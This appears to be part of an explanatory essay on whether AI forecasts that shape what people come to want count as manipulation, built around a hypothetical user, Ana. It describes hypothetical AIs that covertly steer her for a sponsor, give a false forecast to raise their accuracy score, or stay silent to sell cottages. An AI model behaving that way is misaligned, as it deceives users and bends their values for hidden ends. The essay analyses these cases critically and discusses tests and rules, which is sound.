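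Another influential definition, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The sponsored AI clearly meets this definition and the explaining AI clearly doesn't. Whether the rule-based AI meets it depends on whether Ana could easily find the rule and understand its effect on her, and publishing the rule in a technical report probably wouldn't be enough. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that discloses manipulation to users, uses a narrower definition, in which AI manipulation means covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. The rule-based AI has no such objective.

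Hiddenness can't be the whole explanation of what makes influence manipulative, since people notice nagging and guilt trips. An AI that told Ana every morning how much she would regret staying in the city would hide nothing, but many people would still call it manipulative.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers mostly had human manipulators in mind. Carroll and colleagues describe four criteria for manipulation, focusing on AI systems that learn to manipulate although nobody designed them to.

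- Incentive: the system earns more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve its objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: on one common definition, people would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

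The table applies these criteria to Ana, using the invented ratings of her two possible lives to measure harm.

| | Rule-based (20%) | Sponsored (80%) | Score-maximising (4%) | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change her | No | Yes, cottage sales | Yes, a better score | No |
| Intent to change her | No | Yes | Yes, if it plans for its influence | Only to inform her |
| Covertness | Partial | High | High | Low |
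| Worse than silence? | By her later values | By her current values | By her later values | Hardly, by either |

Harm is the least helpful criterion in Ana's case. By her current values, the score-maximising AI's false forecast is worth about 9.5 to her, more than silence or any accurate forecast, because it makes her very likely to stay a city-lover, but by her later values the sponsored AI does best. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which influence is harmful always involves a value judgement.

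Intent is easier to test. Carroll and colleagues mention checking whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. Developers could simulate a version of Ana whose chance of preferring the country is 20% whatever she hears. The rule-based AI would still announce 20%. The score-maximising AI would switch from 4% to 20%, since exaggerating would no longer improve its score. The sponsored AI would also have to switch from 80% to 20% to stay accurate. A forecast of 20% was already correct for the real Ana, so the switch shows that both AIs had been choosing their forecasts for their effect on Ana.

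This test can miss a system that learned by trial and error. Suppose a company tried different announcements on different groups, found that 4% scored best, and programmed its AI to repeat 4% to everyone. The AI would still announce 4% in the simulation. It has no plan of its own, but the company chose the number for its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, some philosophers call the result in such cases manipulation only in a looser sense, while others trace it to designers who didn't take enough care. The second view seems to fit Ana's case better, because she is misled in the same way whether the planning happened inside the AI or in the company's experiments.

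When influence isn't covert, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if the person meaningfully agrees to it and coercion if they don't. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable choice. If Ana knew about the sponsor and wished the AI would stop, she could still ignore its 80% forecast, so the influence would be unwelcome but not coercive.

### Whether Ana takes part in the change

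In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it came about, whatever the new values are. Ammann calls a change illegitimate if something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct it and correct its course. One example compares a man who suspects there is more to jazz than he can hear, and keeps listening until he loves it, with a woman who learns to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Both come to love jazz, but only the man's change seems legitimate.

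Ammann is especially worried about forecasters that influence what they forecast. A firm with enough influence can in effect choose a future and then predict it. Ammann argues that this puts pressure on people's values to become simpler. For example, an assistant that predicts what someone wants to eat could improve its record by narrowing their taste to burgers and fries. The score-maximising AI similarly makes Ana a more predictable city-lover.

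A comment under Ammann's post distinguishes incentivised influence, where a system changes people because this serves its objective, from accidental side effects. The commenter points out that many recommender systems look only one step ahead, and that clickbait can make people less predictable later. Ammann accepts the distinction but replies that it depends on what we count as the optimiser. An AI might have no incentive to influence people even though the company or market around it does.

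Heitzig wants a rule fixed in advance because an oracle could learn to use any choice left to it to bring about outcomes it favours. A rule solves that problem, but it doesn't give Ana the choice. She had no part in selecting 20%, and she can't correct the course of an influence she doesn't know about. Ammann's account therefore gives a reason to object to the rule-based AI, even though the AI has no incentive or intent to change her.

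Someone other than the AI may also have chosen the rule for its effect on users. Suppose a company that rents out city flats knows that most of its users have baselines below 50%. If they react as Ana does, a rule that starts from the baseline will make most of them more attached to the city. The company could adopt the rule for that reason, and the AI would follow it without any bias of its own. To tell whether the company was impartial, we would need to know whether it would have kept the rule if most users had ended up in the country. Fixing a rule in advance therefore doesn't rule out manipulation, although it prevents a company from picking a different forecast for each user.

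Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible preference change from manipulation partly by what people want. People have preferences about which preferences to have and how their preferences form. Ana may not mind if a wet weekend in a village changes what she wants, but she may object if an advertisement does. Franklin and colleagues favour ways of changing preferences that aren't manipulative, serve the person's interests and help them towards their own goals.

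The sponsored AI fails this standard because it serves the cottage firm. The rule-based AI might pass if Ana likes the idea of hearing where re-forecasting from her baseline leads. But Franklin and colleagues also cite Ben Colburn, who objects to unconscious influence because it leaves people unable to understand why they have their preferences. If asked in five years why she loves the city, Ana would probably mention her choir and friends, not the forecast that led her to join the choir.

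All these accounts give grounds for objecting to the sponsored and score-maximising AIs, on at least some of their criteria, and few for objecting to the explaining AI. They disagree most about the rule-based AI, which doesn't look manipulative if manipulation requires a motive, but looks much more so if manipulation depends on what Ana understands and controls.

### Whether an unavoidable choice can be manipulation

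On a stricter view, any choice among the three correct forecasts steers Ana, regardless of motives or rules. Accuracy doesn't favour any of the three, so whatever makes the AI announce one of them also determines where she will probably end up.

The usual reply comes from the debate over nudges. A surgeon has to mention either an operation's survival rate or its death rate, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Since neither can avoid influencing people, some defenders of nudges argue that choosing the influence deliberately isn't manipulative.

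The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry answers with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He uses this as cover to push a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The push isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was unavoidable. Similarly, the need to tell Ana something excuses influencing her, but it doesn't excuse picking 80% to sell cottages. The defence does apply to the rule-based AI if its developers chose the rule without regard to where it sends people.

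Even for the rule-based AI, the defence is weaker than for the surgeon, because the AI doesn't have to announce a single number. It could tell Ana about all three forecasts, as the explaining AI does, or say nothing. The surgeon can give both figures, and only has to decide which to mention first.

Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would be too strict. Carroll and colleagues point out that a tutoring system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more would then count as manipulative. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, makes the related point that even plain facts can change what a person wants. If Ana learns that village buses run until midnight, she may become more likely to prefer the country, but nobody has manipulated her.

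The essay's main argument is that there may be no principled line between good counsel and manipulation. One line it considers is that an AI should provide relevant information without trying to steer what the person ends up wanting. This fits the verdict on the sponsored AI. The objection is that a good teacher has to care what students end up believing, and beliefs are entangled with desires.

That is a serious problem for a general definition, but a smaller one for Ana's AI, which can aim for her to understand village life without aiming for her to choose it. It would correct a mistake that favours the country as readily as one that favours the city. The sponsored AI would correct the belief that buses stop at six, but would not correct her if she wrongly thought the village had a doctor. Developers could test for this bias with simulated users who make both kinds of mistake.

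Manipulation isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes Irving, who manipulates Tonya to keep her from returning to an abusive partner. Many people would excuse him but still think it would have been better to find another way. An AI forecasting Ana's preferences seldom has this excuse, because it can nearly always explain the choice to her instead.

### Why silence is also a choice

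Refusing to give a forecast can also steer Ana, because once she has asked for one, she may react to the refusal. If she suspected that the AI was hiding bad news about her life in the city, her chance of preferring the country might rise from 40% to, say, 45%.

An AI can also choose silence for its effect. Suppose a user called Ben also has a baseline of 40%, but the only accurate forecast for him is 20%. The cottage firm's AI can't tell him 80% without being wrong. If it tells him 20%, about 200 of every thousand people like him will come to prefer the country, and if it says nothing, about 400 will. The firm therefore gets twice as many likely customers when its AI stays silent, and Ben couldn't tell why he didn't get an answer.

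An AI that never answered would avoid this bias, but it would also withhold help from people who want to change. For example, a user who already hoped to learn to enjoy quiet would miss the encouragement a forecast might have given her. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

Silence still has one advantage over an unexplained number. Ana knows she hasn't received an answer, so she won't mistake the silence for a fact about herself. If the AI also says why it is declining, it keeps most of that advantage and gives her less reason to suspect bad news. But giving that reason already explains part of the choice of forecasts, so the AI might as well explain the choice fully.

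### Telling Ana about the choice

The explanation is also an announcement, and in the earlier example, hearing it halved Ana's response to forecasts, which made the explanation false. The AI can avoid this by telling her that forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would each have been correct if she had heard only the number, but that now she has heard this explanation, her chance is about 39%. Her reaction can't make the first claim false, because it is about what would have happened, and the second claim already accounts for her reaction. The whole message is therefore a fixed point, just as a single number can be.

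The explanation may not weaken her response that much. If all three forecasts would still come true after she heard it, the AI shouldn't add a final number, because it would again be choosing among the three. It could instead describe what tends to lead people each way, such as regular weekends in a village or a choir in the city, and leave the decision to her.

The AI would still have to make some choices of wording. Suppose that Ana has a 41% chance of preferring the country if the AI mentions it first, and a 39% chance if it mentions the city first. The AI has to put one of them first, so it still influences her, but only by two percentage points, whereas choosing between unexplained forecasts of 20% and 80% moves her by 60 percentage points. The AI could also pick the order at random, so that nobody could use it to favour one side. Some influence would remain, but it would be about as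 small as that of any human adviser, who also has to mention one option first.

The AI has to be honest about its motives as well as its forecasts. The sponsored AI could mention all three forecasts and then spend ten minutes describing cottages. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. An AI that admits to some influence might earn trust and then exploit it. To give informed agreement, Ana would need to know who benefits from her choice.

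She may also not want a long explanation of fixed points. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends that AI advisers flag new considerations openly, and raise them more readily when the stakes are high and the user is likely to be receptive. Where Ana will live and what she will care about are important enough to justify a short warning. If she had asked which of two jokes she would prefer, the AI could reasonably omit the warning.

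### Whose consent counts

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. But later approval is weak evidence when the forecast helped shape the person giving it. The essay on empowerment and corrigibility points out that even a victim of successful brainwashing would be happy to have been brainwashed.

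The best remedy is to ask Ana to consent to a method, rather than a result, before she hears any number. She could choose to hear one number produced by a stated rule, a range, a full explanation or nothing. If she picks the single number knowing that others would also have come true, her choice is a good answer to the objection that she took no part in the selection, even though the rule-based AI's forecast of 20% still influences her.

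Asking beforehand isn't perfectly neutral either, because people often form preferences while answering questions about them. But the question about method doesn't have to favour the city or the country, and Ana answers it before any forecast has changed her. She is also entitled to agree to an influence without knowing exactly who she will become, as people do when they go to university or move abroad.

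Consent given once shouldn't last for five years regardless of what happens. After a year, the AI could remind Ana what it had told her and ask whether she still wanted to continue. By then the forecast would have partly shaped her, so her approval would be weak evidence that all was well. A complaint about the method would be more useful. If she said she hadn't realised the forecast might change her, the disclosure had failed, whether or not she now liked the result.

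### What current rules cover

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, and authorities have to assess each case individually. The relevant part of *Article 5* has four main conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
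- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a practice is prohibited under the European Commission's guidelines only if it meets every condition of a ban. The guidelines aren't binding.

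The sponsored AI might meet the first condition, because it hides both its sponsor and the other accurate forecasts. But the forecast it gives is accurate, and a lawyer could dispute whether leaving out the others is deceptive. Harm is the larger obstacle. If Ana buys a cottage and loves living there, it will be hard to show that she suffered significant harm. The case would be stronger if she lost a lot of money on the cottage or couldn't move back.

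The score-maximising AI gives a false number, which looks more clearly deceptive. Its developers may not have meant to mislead anyone, but that might not protect them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulative techniques can apply without intent to manipulate. The word "purposefully" in the ban leaves some doubt about how this applies to learned behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the final law, proposed counting an AI as acting purposefully if it systematically plans for its effects, whatever its designers intended. Even on that reading, a regulator would have to show harm.

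Ana's case also exposes two gaps in the ban. First, it covers behaviour and decisions, not preferences. If the forecast makes her long for the country but she stays in town for her job, there may be no distorted decision. Second, because the forecast only changes probabilities, it is hard to show what any one person would have done without it. If a thousand people hear a forecast of 80% instead of no forecast, about 400 more of them will come to prefer the country, but nobody can tell which ones.

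*EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a page on an independent information site, states that neither disclosure nor consent makes a banned practice lawful, so consent wouldn't legalize a practice that met all the conditions. Disclosure can still affect whether a practice meets them, because an AI that clearly explains the choice is much less likely to be using a deceptive technique. The explaining AI would almost certainly be legal, and the rule-based AI probably would be too.

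AI companies' own rules are in some ways broader, because they don't require proof of significant harm. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency. It also counts false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing as deception. A forecast of 80% that Ana takes for a neutral finding about herself comes close to fitting that description. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong, and the sponsored AI would fail that check.

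The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. This prohibition plainly covers an AI that picks its forecasts because it prefers country-lovers. It fits the rule-based AI less well because that AI has no agenda, although the other accurate forecasts are surely relevant facts.

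Both companies' principles therefore favour telling Ana that several forecasts would have come true. They are much less useful for choosing a number if she insists on hearing only one. They also can't guarantee how a trained model will behave. A model rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to say 4% whatever its written rules require, so a company would have to test it on simulated people who react to forecasts in different ways.
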